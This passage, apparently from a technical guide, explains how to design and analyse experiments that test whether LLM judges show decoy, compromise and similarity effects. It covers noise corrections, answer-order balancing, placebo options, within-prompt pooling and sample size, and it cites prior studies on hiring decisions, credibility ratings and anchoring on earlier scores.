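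Suppose C has no effect on any prompt, and the log-odds have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the two-answer menu and 0.2 on the three-answer menu. If the errors are normally distributed, noise alone produces an average absolute shift of 0.18. One could try to correct for this by running each menu twice and subtracting the average absolute difference between repeats. That difference is 0.11 for the smaller menu and 0.23 for the larger, or 0.17 on average. Subtracting it still leaves an apparent shift of 0.01. Rajput and colleagues saw the same upward bias when they tried this kind of subtraction on simulated data.

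Squares solve the problem because the variances of independent errors add. Let δ be the true shift, and let e₃ and e₂ be the errors on the three-answer and two-answer menus, with variances σ₃² and σ₂². The measured shift is δ + e₃ − e₂, so on average

ΔL² = δ² + σ₃² + σ₂²

Now run each menu a second time. The true log-odds cancel from the difference between the two runs, leaving only two independent errors. If n₃ and n₂ are these repeat differences, then on average n₃² = 2σ₃² and n₂² = 2σ₂². Half their sum is exactly the noise in the squared shift, so Rajput and colleagues define the squared excess as

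y = ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2

The squared shift minus the correction averages δ², however noisy each menu is. In the example with no effect, the average squared shift is 0.05 and the correction is (0.08 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.05, which leaves zero.

For one prompt with a measured shift of 0.30 and repeat differences of 0.20 and 0.10, the calculation is

y = 0.09 − (0.04 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.065

The square root is about 0.25, but this means little for a single prompt because the correction works only on average. With the same repeat differences and a measured shift of 0.10, y would be 0.01 − 0.025 = −0.015, even though a true squared shift cannot be negative. The experimenter should keep negative values, because dropping them would bring back the upward bias, and should average y over all prompts before taking the square root.

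The formula assumes the measured shift comes from one run of each menu. If it comes from the average of both runs, the noise in its square is half as large, so the correction becomes a quarter of the sum. Each repeat must also be a new judgement. A provider or testing tool may cache a reply and return it again, which makes the judge look perfectly consistent, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* turned caching off for its repeat test.

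The squared excess measures how far C moves preferences but not in which direction. A compromise or attraction effect has a predicted direction, so an experiment on either should also report the ordinary average shift.

### Answer order

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges with the answers in both orders and found a tendency to favour the first answer. Its strength depended on the language and on what the judge was assessing, so subtracting one fixed amount can't correct for it. The usual remedy is to show the answers in every order and average the results.

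Three answers have six possible orders, but some experimenters use only the three rotations (ABC, BCA and CAB), which put each answer in each position once. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used these rotations to test judges on three-answer menus. However, A comes before B in two of the three rotations, so a judge that favours the earlier of two answers will still lean towards A over B. Using all six orders avoids this. The two-answer menu needs both orders, and the same total number of runs as the three-answer menu so that the estimates for the two menus are about equally precise.

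The results for each position of C are worth reporting along with the average, because Rajput and colleagues found that an added label similar to one of the originals had a larger effect when it came first.

### Earlier messages and earlier scores

A judge may also react to what came before the menu. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions answered mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier answers moved the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large on questions where the model had been uncertain, and it was no stronger after 50 earlier answers than after five.

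The direction of the shift is less clear than its size. Temkit interprets the result as a pull towards the earlier verdicts, but the average score is negative, which the paper defines as a move away from them. Temkit also couldn't classify about 7% of the replies, and the effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about them.

An experimenter should start a new conversation for every judgement, rather than ask about A and B and then add C in the same conversation. Otherwise the judge might repeat its first verdict and hide a real effect, much as Huber and colleagues think their students did when they chose again two weeks later. The earlier discussion might also affect its verdict on A for reasons unrelated to C.

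Earlier scores are a separate problem, because a grading system may include them in the prompt even when every judgement starts a new conversation. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts also labelled the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had chosen at random from scores below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with these prompts. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B.

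Telling the judge to ignore this information did not reliably help. In a test with GPT-4.1 on one text, the score dropped by 0.43 points without a warning and 0.46 with one. Asking for a step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. The warning did prevent the average loss of accuracy in a separate task that involved sorting business messages into categories. It is safest to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

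Suppose a developer has a judge score answers A and B, then shows it those scores along with a new answer C. If the gap between the scores for A and B changes, the earlier scores may be responsible. An equal drop in both scores would not change the gap, but the developer can't safely assume the drops are equal. In this study, they varied by type of text, from 0.05 points for code reviews to 0.34 for factual questions.

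The judge can change during an experiment. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that moving to a newer version in the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. If all the two-answer menus ran before such a change and all the three-answer menus ran after it, the difference would look like a context effect. Rajput and colleagues fixed the version, ran all their menus in one shuffled sequence, and repeated the two-answer menus at the end. The average change was −0.001, so a change in the judge over time can't explain their results.

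### Why the added answer needs a placebo

Adding any answer makes the prompt longer and gives the judge more options. The effect of C may therefore have nothing to do with being an extreme, a decoy or a near-copy. To isolate that relation, an experimenter can compare C with a placebo option, an added answer of the same strength that lacks the relation under test. Both menus then have three answers, and the shift becomes

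ΔL = L(A, B, C) − L(A, B, placebo)

A placebo for the compromise effect, for example, would be as strong as C but would not put A in the middle.

Equal strength matters because judges make careless choices. Suppose a judge follows Luce's rule 80% of the time and picks a position at random the other 20%. Let A have a strength of 4 and B a strength of 1, and compare a weak third answer with a strong one:

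| Strength of the third answer | A's share | B's share | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3.0 to 1 |
| 10 | 28% | 12% | 2.3 to 1 |

The random choices give each answer a fixed 6.7% of the total. When a strong third answer, C, takes most of the deliberate choices, the random ones make up more of what A and B receive, which moves the odds between them towards even. The log-odds shift is −0.25, although only C's strength has changed. Bakshi and colleagues point out that balancing the order doesn't remove this error, because a judge that picks positions at random still moves every answer towards an equal share. A placebo as strong as C causes the same shift, so comparing the two cancels the error.

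Bakshi and colleagues estimated each model's strength from pairwise comparisons of answers. For the placebo, they chose the unrelated model closest in strength to the one it replaced. They also tested a randomly chosen unrelated model, which shows how much the matching matters. In their study of earlier scores, Kapetanovic and colleagues had no similar control that replaced the score with an irrelevant number, so they can't say how much of the drop came from the score and how much from the attempt number or the layout.

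### How pooling prompts can create a shift

A placebo that matches C on average may still be stronger than C on some prompts and weaker on others, and this can produce a shift even if the judge follows Luce's rule. Suppose two similar models, S1 and S2, give strong answers to the same prompts. A third model, T, does well on different prompts, and an unrelated model, U, serves as the placebo.

| Model | Strength on prompt 1 | Strength on prompt 2 |
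|---|---|---|
| S1 | 4 | 1 |
| S2 | 4 | 1 |
| T | 1 | 4 |
| U | 1 | 1 |

On prompt 1 the odds of T over S1 are always 1 to 4, and on prompt 2 they are always 4 to 1. Neither depends on the third answer. Now add up the choices over both prompts, with 18 runs of each menu on each prompt:

| Menu | S1 on prompt 1 | T on prompt 1 | S1 on prompt 2 | T on prompt 2 | Pooled odds of T over S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
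| S1, T and U | 12 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 15/15 = 1.00 |
| S1, T and S2 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 14/11 = 1.27 |

Replacing U with S2 shifts the log-odds by 0.24 towards T. The shift comes from adding the two prompts together, although it looks just like a similarity effect. On prompt 1, where S1 is strong, S2 takes choices from S1 and T in equal proportion. That leaves fewer choices of S1 or T on that prompt, so the prompt where T is strong counts for more in the total.

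Matching U's average strength to S2's does not help. S2's average is 2.5, and if U had a strength of 2.5 on both prompts, the pooled odds with U would still be 1.00. Mixing prompts causes the same problem as mixing shoppers with different tastes did in the human data.

The solution is to compare the menus within each prompt and only then combine the results. With many runs per prompt, one can calculate a shift for each and take the average. With only a few runs, many prompts will have zero counts, and the Mantel–Haenszel method is more practical. For each prompt it multiplies T's count on the test menu by S1's count on the placebo menu, and S1's count on the test menu by T's count on the placebo menu. It divides both products by the total number of choices of S1 and T on that prompt, adds up each kind over all prompts, and divides the first sum by the second. In the example this gives

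(2 × 12/25 + 12 × 3/30) / (8 × 3/25 + 3 × 12/30) = 2.16 / 2.16 = 1

The odds ratio is 1, so the apparent effect disappears. This matters in practice because Bakshi and colleagues found an average shift of 0.10 when they pooled prompts but only 0.03 within prompts, with an interval that included zero.

### Sample size and preregistration

The number of prompts matters more than the number of calls, because judgements of the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Temkit calculated that 8,387 measurements on 63 test items carried about as much information as 870 independent ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues had over 185,000 valid scores but only 20 texts, and they calculated their uncertainty by resampling the texts. An experiment on menus should likewise resample whole prompts, keeping all the runs of each prompt together.

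To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift d at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about (2.8 × s/d)² prompts, where s is the standard deviation of the measured shifts. Suppose each prompt has two menus of three answers, and a judge sees each menu 24 times, four times in each order. If the judge chooses A and B about 40% of the time each, sampling error gives the measured shift for one prompt a variance of about 0.42. If the true shifts also have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, s is √(0.42 + 0.09) = 0.71. Detecting an average shift of 0.1 then takes about 400 prompts and 19,200 calls, and detecting a shift of 0.05 takes four times as many.

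For a fixed number of calls, using more prompts with fewer repeats gives a more precise average, as long as there are enough choices to estimate the odds and at least two repeats of each menu for the noise correction. Studies of repeatability recommend more repeats because they aim for a dependable verdict on each prompt, which a test of the average shift does not require. Ayyagari suggests at least five runs for leaderboards, and Yagubyan found that it took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the result of 50 runs 95% of the time.

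Testing for any kind of violation of Luce's rule is much harder than testing for one particular effect. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Seshadri and Ugander that general tests need very large samples. A researcher who names the effect, its direction and the menus in advance only has to measure a single average.

That is one reason to preregister the experiment by recording the plan before collecting data. Another is that an experimenter who can choose the prompts, added answers and smoothing constant afterwards has many chances to find a shift. Rajput and colleagues fixed their items, added options and analysis code before the first measurement, wrote a decision rule for each hypothesis, and adjusted their significance tests for the number of comparisons.

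They also used a separate run to choose the prompts where the two answers were close. If an experimenter selects prompts that looked close on the two-answer menu and reuses those runs as the baseline, some of the prompts will have looked close only because of measurement error. Their true odds are further from even, so the next measurement will tend to move away from even regardless of which answer is added.

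The plan should also define what would count as no effect. A shift that doesn't differ significantly from zero may only mean that the experiment was too small. It is better to set a margin in advance, such as ±0.10, and conclude there is no meaningful effect only if the whole confidence interval falls inside it.

### Checklist for a menu experiment

1. Choose the effect, its predicted direction, the smallest shift that matters and the number of prompts, and record the analysis plan.
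2. Select close pairs of answers from runs that will not serve as measurements.
3. For each prompt, prepare a test answer and a placebo of equal strength, and check the match on that prompt as well as on average.
4. Fix the model version and start a new conversation for every judgement, with no earlier verdicts or scores in the prompt.
5. Show every menu in all its orders, at least twice, with stored replies turned off.
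6. Shuffle the calls so that different menus run side by side, and repeat some of the first ones at the end.
7. Calculate the log-odds shift within each prompt before averaging.
8. Report the average shift with its direction, the root of the average squared excess, and the reversal rate next to the rate on identical repeats.
9. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.

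## Testing for an attraction effect with a clearly worse option

An attraction test adds an answer that is clearly worse than one of the original two but not clearly worse than the other. Suppose a judge rates answers on accuracy and clarity, each out of ten. Answer A is more accurate and answer B is clearer, and each has its own decoy:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Worse on both attributes than |
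|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | neither |
| B | 5 | 8 | neither |
| Decoy for A | 7 | 4 | A only |
| Decoy for B | 4 | 7 | B only |

An answer that scores 4 on both attributes would be worse than both A and B, so it would give the judge no reason to favour one over the other.

### Why the test needs two decoys

If an experimenter uses only the decoy for A and sees A win most of the choices, the judge may simply like A better. The log-odds shift removes this fixed liking but not the effects of adding any third answer. With a decoy for each side, the experimenter can compare the two larger menus directly:

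attraction = ½ × [L(A, B, decoy for A) − L(A, B, decoy for B)]

A fixed preference for A adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels. The effect of a longer prompt also cancels if it is the same for both menus. Each decoy serves as a control for the other, as long as the two are equally weak. Halving the difference gives the average shift per decoy.

The shares below are invented. One judge gives more weight to accuracy whenever there is a third answer, while the other has a real attraction effect.

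| Invented judge | Menu | A | B | Decoy | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-leaning | A and B | 50% | 50% | – | 1.0 |
| Accuracy-leaning | with decoy for A | 63% | 35% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Accuracy-leaning | with decoy for B | 63% | 35% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Decoy-sensitive | A and B | 60% | 40% | – | 1.5 |
| Decoy-sensitive | with decoy for A | 72% | 24% | 4% | 3.0 |
| Decoy-sensitive | with decoy for B | 48% | 48% | 4% | 1.0 |

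An experimenter who gave the accuracy-leaning judge only the decoy for A would measure a shift of ln 1.8 = 0.59 and mistake it for an attraction effect. Using both decoys gives a result of zero for this judge and ½ × (ln 3 − ln 1) = 0.55 for the decoy-sensitive judge. The decoy-sensitive judge also violates regularity, because each target's raw share rises when its decoy is added.

### The hiring study

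In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) ran a detailed early test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models chose among job candidates, so the test is evidence about how language models choose, not how they grade answers. Valkanova and Yordanov prompted the models to act as an experienced and fair recruiter and pick one candidate based on two equally important qualifications. For four of the six jobs (nurse, welder, house cleaner and full-stack developer), both qualifications were years of experience. For mechanical engineers and social psychologists, one was a degree.

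| Candidate | Jobs with two kinds of experience | Jobs with a degree and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 and 6 years | PhD, 3 years |
| Competitor | 6 and 3 years | Bachelor's, 6 years |
| Decoy | 2 and 5 years | Master's, 2 years |

Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the choices over all six orders of the candidates. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and sampled 600 choices per menu from GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available. They measured the rise in the target's raw share, so any real increase violates regularity.

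The decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4. All five GPT-4 increases were statistically significant (p < .01), and the average increase was larger for GPT-4. Valkanova and Yordanov chart the sizes of the increases instead of listing them, but they describe one extreme case. With the nurse candidates in one particular order, GPT-4 almost never chose the target without the decoy and almost always chose it with the decoy. Results varied widely with the order, so this case is a poor guide to the typical size. Six jobs is also a small sample to generalize from.

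The strongest evidence comes from giving the decoy every combination of qualifications and mapping the results. A decoy that was worse than only one candidate, whether the target or the competitor, helped that candidate. A fixed preference for one candidate can't explain this, because which candidate benefited depended on the decoy. Decoys that were worse than both had little influence.

The maps also show that a test with only one decoy can easily miss the effect. For mechanical engineers, GPT-4 showed no effect when the decoy had a master's degree, but a significant one when the decoy, like the target, had a PhD. For jobs with two kinds of experience, the effect was strongest when the decoy was worse than the target on both. An experimenter who uses a map to find the best decoy position should still confirm it with new data.

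The decoy with 2 and 5 years of experience has 7 years in total, while the target and the competitor both have 9. A model that added up the years would rate the decoy equally inferior to both, as people do when they judge rectangles by area. The effect therefore suggests that the models compared the qualifications one at a time, which is probably harder to do with two paragraphs of text than with two short numbers.

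Some positions on the map made the decoy better than the target. Valkanova and Yordanov made these decoys ineligible by stating that they lacked the required work permit. Psychologists call such an option a phantom decoy, and it tends to make people choose the option it beats more often. It tended to do the same with the models, though less consistently than ordinary decoys did. Other positions tested a different effect. When a decoy with 1 and 8 years made the target the middle candidate, GPT-4 chose the target more often, which suggests a compromise effect.

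### Decoy gender and warnings

Valkanova and Yordanov also varied the candidates' gender through the pronouns "his" and "her". With GPT-3.5, a decoy helped the target significantly more when the two had the same gender. Male targets almost always gained from a decoy of either gender, so the researchers go too far in concluding that decoys worked only when the genders matched. For two jobs, a male decoy made GPT-3.5 choose the better-qualified female target less often. GPT-4 showed no overall difference, though the decoy's gender seemed to matter for three of the six jobs.

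Gender does not affect a candidate's qualifications, so the GPT-3.5 result suggests that a decoy works better when it is easy to compare with its target. A shared tone or layout could have the same effect in written answers, so an experimenter should write each decoy in the same style as its target.

A warning about the attraction effect did not significantly change its average size in either model. The warning explained the effect, gave an example, and advised the model to compare candidates in pairs and ignore any candidate who was worse than another on every qualification. The test covered only six jobs, so it could have missed a moderate reduction. With GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists but slightly increased it for the other four jobs. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role also made no significant difference.

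Valkanova and Yordanov point out that a bias like this gives applicants a reason to submit a second, inferior CV alongside their real one. A system that submits both a final answer and a weaker draft of it could accidentally create the same problem for a listwise judge.

### Credibility ratings by people and models

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, studied a task closer to grading, in which crowd workers and language models rated the credibility of online medical information. Both sometimes gave a piece of misinformation a higher rating when a more blatant piece appeared with it, and this happened across more topics and conditions with the models than with people. The effect was clearest for GPT-4o. But it was much weaker when each prompt covered only one search query, so material from other queries in the same prompt may have contributed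 to it.

This is good reason to suspect that a weak text can raise the score of a better one, which matters for any judge that scores several answers in one prompt. It is weaker evidence of a strict attraction effect, because credibility is a single attribute and a blatantly false page is worse than every other page, not just its target. If it raised all the other scores equally, the preference between those pages would stay the same.

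### What later tests cover

Most later experiments also used models as choosers. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) reports that several GPT models showed every effect tested. These included attraction and its opposite, repulsion, in which a decoy drives choices away from the option it resembles. The abstract gives no effect sizes. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bösch that found a decoy effect in agents that choose products through a graphical interface.

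Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got a different result. They created "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and having it answer as that person would. They offered 501 people and their twins the same choices of printers, televisions and telephone plans, described by price and quality. The decoy made people choose the target more often (p = .01), but its estimated effect on the twins was slightly negative and not significant (p = .10).

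Overall, the twins chose the target far more often than people did, even when there was no decoy, so a decoy may have had little room to raise the target's share. Adding a decoy for the competitor could have shown whether the twins' preference could shift toward the competitor.

Newer models are not necessarily less sensitive to context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that cues about the purpose of a purchase affected models' choices, and that neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced this effect. Reasoning increased it in two of the Qwen models. These results concern cues in the prompt, though, not added options. Some other biases do disappear in stronger models. For example, among the fifteen judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), cheap ones strongly favoured long answers while frontier ones did not.

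None of these studies tests for an attraction effect in a current judge of written answers. Bakshi and colleagues tested judges with three answers in 2026, but the added answers came from similar models and were not clearly worse. The older results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't describe current graders, so anyone who wants to know whether a particular judge shows the effect has to test it.

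### Making a clearly worse text answer

An experimenter can make a decoy job candidate by changing two numbers, but making a decoy from a text answer requires rewriting it and then checking that it is worse. For the blue-sky question, suppose answer A explains the physics correctly in dense prose, and answer B is easy to read but leaves out most of the physics. To make a decoy for A, the experimenter copies it, adds a small factual error and muddles one explanation. The copy must remain more accurate than B. The decoy for B needs matching changes, and both decoys should keep the length and format of their targets.

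Independent raters should then score every answer for accuracy and clarity, without knowing which ones are decoys. They can be people or models, but not the judge under test. Each rater should see one answer at a time, because side-by-side ratings could be biased by the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

The judge must also detect the difference, as people did with Rath and colleagues' star shapes. Two pairwise comparisons can check this. If A beats its decoy 97% of the time and B beats it 60% of the time, the judge detects the intended asymmetry. If both beat it 97% of the time, the judge probably rates the decoy as worse than both, and a null result would provide little evidence about attraction.

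The phone example in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) shows what can go wrong without such checks. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models, and list the decoy effect among the eight biases they studied. In their template, the target phone has a battery of 3,000 or 4,000 mAh and a price of $800 or $900. The decoy has the same camera and memory, a battery of 2,500 or 3,500 mAh, and a price of $600, $850 or $1,000. Some decoys are therefore cheaper than the target or have a better battery. If the experiment used every combination equally, only 9 of the 24 would have a decoy no better than the target on either price or battery. The template also labels the third phone "Decoy", so the models could have responded to the word itself.

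A decoy that is only similar to its target doesn't test attraction either. The classifier study by Rajput and colleagues, for example, uses "decoy" for labels that resemble one of the original two without being worse on every attribute. If the decoy is a copy of A, a similarity effect could hide the attraction effect. The experimenter should therefore report how often the judge picks the decoy. If the judge picks it more than a few percent of the time, it probably isn't clearly worse.

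### Textbook decoys and the human baseline

The best-known decoy example involves subscriptions to *The Economist*, and it is very probably in language models' training data. In an experiment by the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, described in Wikipedia's *Decoy effect*, students could choose an online subscription or a $125 subscription that included print and online access, and 32% chose the more expensive one. When the menu also listed a print-only subscription for $125, nobody chose it, but 84% chose the print and online package.

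A model that recognizes this example may repeat the famous result or try to avoid the bias, and neither response shows how it would treat new options. Peng and colleagues saw a possible case of this when testing the default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option. When they used a famous organ-donation question word for word, the default strongly affected the digital twins but had no significant effect on people. In a less familiar question about green energy, the default strongly affected people but not the twins. The researchers suggest that the organ-donation study appears more often in the training data. They wrote all the options for their decoy test from scratch.

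The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that studies behaviour and public policy, reused the subscription example in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Some of the 3,793 British and American adults in its experiment could ask an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice. In user testing, the assistant sometimes identified the print-only option as a decoy that pushes people towards the full package, but still called the full package the most logical choice.

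Among people who had no assistant, adding the decoy did not increase the share who chose the full package, so a human baseline for the attraction effect should not be assumed. The share who chose the cheap online subscription fell from about 78% to 68%, which implies that roughly a tenth of people picked the print-only option even though the full package cost the same. If the full package stayed at 22%, the log-odds shift in its favour was only about 0.14, compared with 2.4 in Ariely's figures.

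The decoy effect was larger among people who had to consult the assistant: the cheap subscription lost about 30 points. But only 70% of that group finished the experiment, against 94% of those without an assistant, and BIT warns that the difference between the groups could shrink substantially or reverse under the least favourable assumptions about who dropped out. To claim that a judge is more or less susceptible than people, researchers therefore need to collect human choices on the same materials at the same time.

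## Testing for a compromise effect

A judge that often picks the moderate answer may just prefer moderate answers. It shows a compromise effect only if its preference changes when the options are changed so that a different answer is in the middle.

Researchers don't always distinguish a compromise effect from the middle option simply being the most popular. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), a theoretical paper, first describes the effect as a middle option becoming the most popular once two extremes flank it, but then examines only whether a choice rule can make the middle option the most popular. A judge that prefers 100-word answers would meet this second condition whenever the middle option is a 100-word answer.

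### Two menus that share a pair

Let four answers lie along one trade-off, from A, which is brief and easy to read, to D, which is long and complete. The experimenter shows the judge two overlapping menus, {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}. Both contain B and C, but B is in the middle of one menu and C is in the middle of the other. If L is now the log-odds of choosing B over C, the measure is

compromise shift = L(A, B, C) − L(B, C, D)

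With invented shares, the calculation looks like this:

| Menu | A | B | C | D | Odds of B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 20% | 50% | 30% | – | 1.67 |
| {B, C, D} | – | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.60 |

The shift is ln 1.67 − ln 0.60 = 1.02. Simonson's calculator experiment had the same design, and his shares of 51% and 37% give a shift of 0.57. Both menus have three answers, so the effects of a longer prompt cancel out. If A and D are equally strong, each also serves as a control for the other.

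A small model shows what the number means. Suppose each answer has a fixed score r, and the judge subtracts a penalty λ from an answer that is one step away from the middle of the menu. C pays the penalty on {A, B, C} and B pays it on {B, C, D}:

L(A, B, C) = r(B) − r(C) + λ

L(B, C, D) = r(B) − r(C) − λ

The difference between the two lines is 2λ, so the penalty λ in the invented example is 0.51. The average of the two lines is r(B) − r(C), the preference with the compromise effect removed. In the example this average is zero, so the judge would score B and C equally without the effect.

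Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters*, made a similar correction for people. They had 550 participants choose between lotteries in ordered lists, and they varied which options were in the middle. A standard model's estimates of the participants' attitudes to risk changed with the options in the middle. When the researchers added a penalty to the model that grew with distance from the middle, the estimates no longer depended on how they arranged the lists.

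### What other explanations predict

Each judge in the next table is invented and follows a single rule.

| Invented judge | Odds of B over C on {A, B, C} | Odds of B over C on {B, C, D} | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Luce's rule and likes B and C equally | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always favours B because its qualities are evenly balanced | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Favours whichever answer is in the middle of the range | 1.67 | 0.60 | +1.02 |
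| Picks the answer nearest to an ideal length that varies between runs | 0.60 | 1.67 | −1.02 |
| Favours the second answer in the list, with answers listed from short to long | 1.33 | 0.75 | +0.58 |

A fixed preference, whether for balance, long answers or 100-word answers, changes B's strength by the same amount on both menus, and the same is true of C. The measured compromise effect is therefore zero, as it is under Luce's rule.

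The judge with a varying ideal produces a similarity effect. Suppose its ideal is A's length in 20% of runs, B's in 30%, C's in 30% and D's in 20%. When D is missing, the runs that would have picked D go to C, so C gets 50% and B gets 30%. When A is missing, its runs go to B, so B gets 50% and C gets 30%. The shift is negative for any mixture of fixed tastes like this, because adding A draws choices only from B, and adding D draws them only from C. A positive shift is therefore better evidence of a context effect than a change in odds usually is.

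A shift of zero is harder to interpret, since the compromise and similarity effects may have cancelled out. Cai and Pleskac (2025), in *Mapping Context Effects Across Preference, Perception, And Belief-based Judgments*, point out that the two effects predict opposite shifts for some added options. They had people judge rectangles, and for each pair they spread 27 third options over the whole range of widths and lengths. The stronger of the original two benefited from a weak third option that was similar to it and from a strong one that was dissimilar. These results come from a conference poster about simple shapes, so they may not carry over to text, but they are a good reason to test A and D at more than one distance from the middle pair.

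The judge that favours the second answer in the list picks it 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. An experimenter who always listed answers from short to long would mistake this for a compromise effect. If the experimenter uses all six orders, every answer is second equally often and the shift disappears from the average. Order can also hide a real effect. *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects* (2023) presents a model of human choice in which attention depends on where the options are, to explain why context effects sometimes vanish or reverse. This is another reason to report the shift for each order as well as the average.

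An attraction effect can also produce a positive shift. If A is so short that the judge considers it plainly worse than B but not plainly worse than C, A is a decoy for B. Each extreme answer therefore has to win a reasonable share of comparisons with its neighbour.

Finally, the whole shift may come from one end of the range. Adding the menu {B, C} shows whether it does:

L(A, B, C) − L(B, C, D) = [L(A, B, C) − L(B, C)] + [L(B, C) − L(B, C, D)]

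In the invented example, if B and C each get 50% when they are the only options, A and D contribute 0.51 each. If the odds of B over C are already 1.67 in that pair, A contributes nothing and D contributes all 1.02. That would be polarization, the one-sided pattern that Simonson and Tversky found with cassette players.

### Answers that are balanced in themselves

A taste for balance is the hardest fixed taste to tell apart from a compromise effect, because people may call a balanced option a compromise whatever its position among the options. Chernev's first experiment, with 360 students, included overlapping menus, so his data can be used to check how well the design separates the two. The products were cordless phones, wines and sunscreens, each with two ratings on the same kind of scale. The table gives the log-odds shift, calculated from his shares, for each pair that appeared on two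 menus. The odds are for the product named first in each pair.

| Pair | Odds when the first product was in the middle | Odds when the second product was in the middle | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither product balanced | 1.24 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Second product balanced | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| First product balanced | 2.85 | 2.18 | +0.27 |

The balanced product took 57% to 60% of choices whether it was at the bottom, in the middle or at the top of the menu. The two shifts that involve it are small, have opposite signs and are well within sampling error, which is consistent with a fixed taste. The pair without a balanced product has a positive shift, as expected under a compromise effect, but with 144 choices per menu it is only about 1.9 standard errors from zero.

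Chernev also predicted that people would favour a balanced option when there are only two options, so neither can be in the middle. A pairwise comparison can therefore reveal a judge's preference for balance before the main test. This check matters most when the prompt asks the judge to rate several qualities on one scale. An answer that seems to deserve 7 for accuracy and 7 for clarity may win on every menu, so that its rival is chosen too rarely to measure a shift. The middle pair should be about equally balanced, for example 8 and 6 for one answer and 6 and 8 for the other.

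### Writing four graded answers

For the blue-sky question, the four answers could have 40, 80, 160 and 320 words. The experimenter should list about a dozen facts in order of importance and write each answer from the top of the list, stopping earlier for the shorter ones. This is better than using the full page from the earlier example as the longest answer, because its formula makes it more technical as well as more complete. The experimenter should also write each answer separately, because if B repeated A's text and added to it, the overlap could cause a similarity effect.

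The steps should be equal because the range of lengths on the menu may affect how much length matters. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) describes two theories of human choice, one in which a wide range gives an attribute more weight by drawing attention to it, and another in which a wide range gives it less weight by making any given difference look small. If D had 2,000 words, the 80-word gap between B and C would look trivial on {B, C, D}, and a judge that fitted the second theory would give less weight to C's extra length. C would then gain on the menu where it is in the middle, which would look like a compromise effect. Equal steps give the two menus equally wide ranges, provided the judge treats every doubling as the same size of step.

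Tone, accuracy and layout must stay the same across the answers being compared, because a difference in tone alone can change which one a model prefers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested typed decision models such as Jev, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone, such as sad or angry, lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

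If a language model writes the different lengths, its instructions should forbid it to correct mistakes. Tripathi and colleagues included such a rule when they had a model restyle answers. An experimenter can then check the four answers in three steps:

1. Independent raters score each answer on its own. Completeness should rise and ease of reading should fall at every step from A to D, while accuracy, tone and technical level stay level.
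2. The judge compares neighbouring answers in pairs. If each wins between about 25% and 75% of the time, the judge treats length as a real trade-off. If it nearly always picks the longer answer, the prompt should say that the user values brevity too.
3. A pointwise reward model scores all four answers, and the experimenter runs those scores through the same analysis. The shift must be exactly zero, so any other result means there is a mistake in the code.

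The earlier sample-size calculation for a shift of 0.10 applies here too, and a shift of that size corresponds to a penalty λ of only 0.05. Adding a fifth answer, E, gives a third menu, {C, D, E}, and a second shift from the pair C and D. It also makes the results easier to interpret, because a judge with a compromise effect picks answers further up the range as the menu moves up, while a judge with a fixed favourite picks the same answer whenever it is available.

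The test is worth repeating with a trade-off other than length, such as cautious versus decisive advice. Judges have well-known preferences about length, and a result that appeared only for length might depend on those preferences in a way the model above leaves out.

### What existing studies measured

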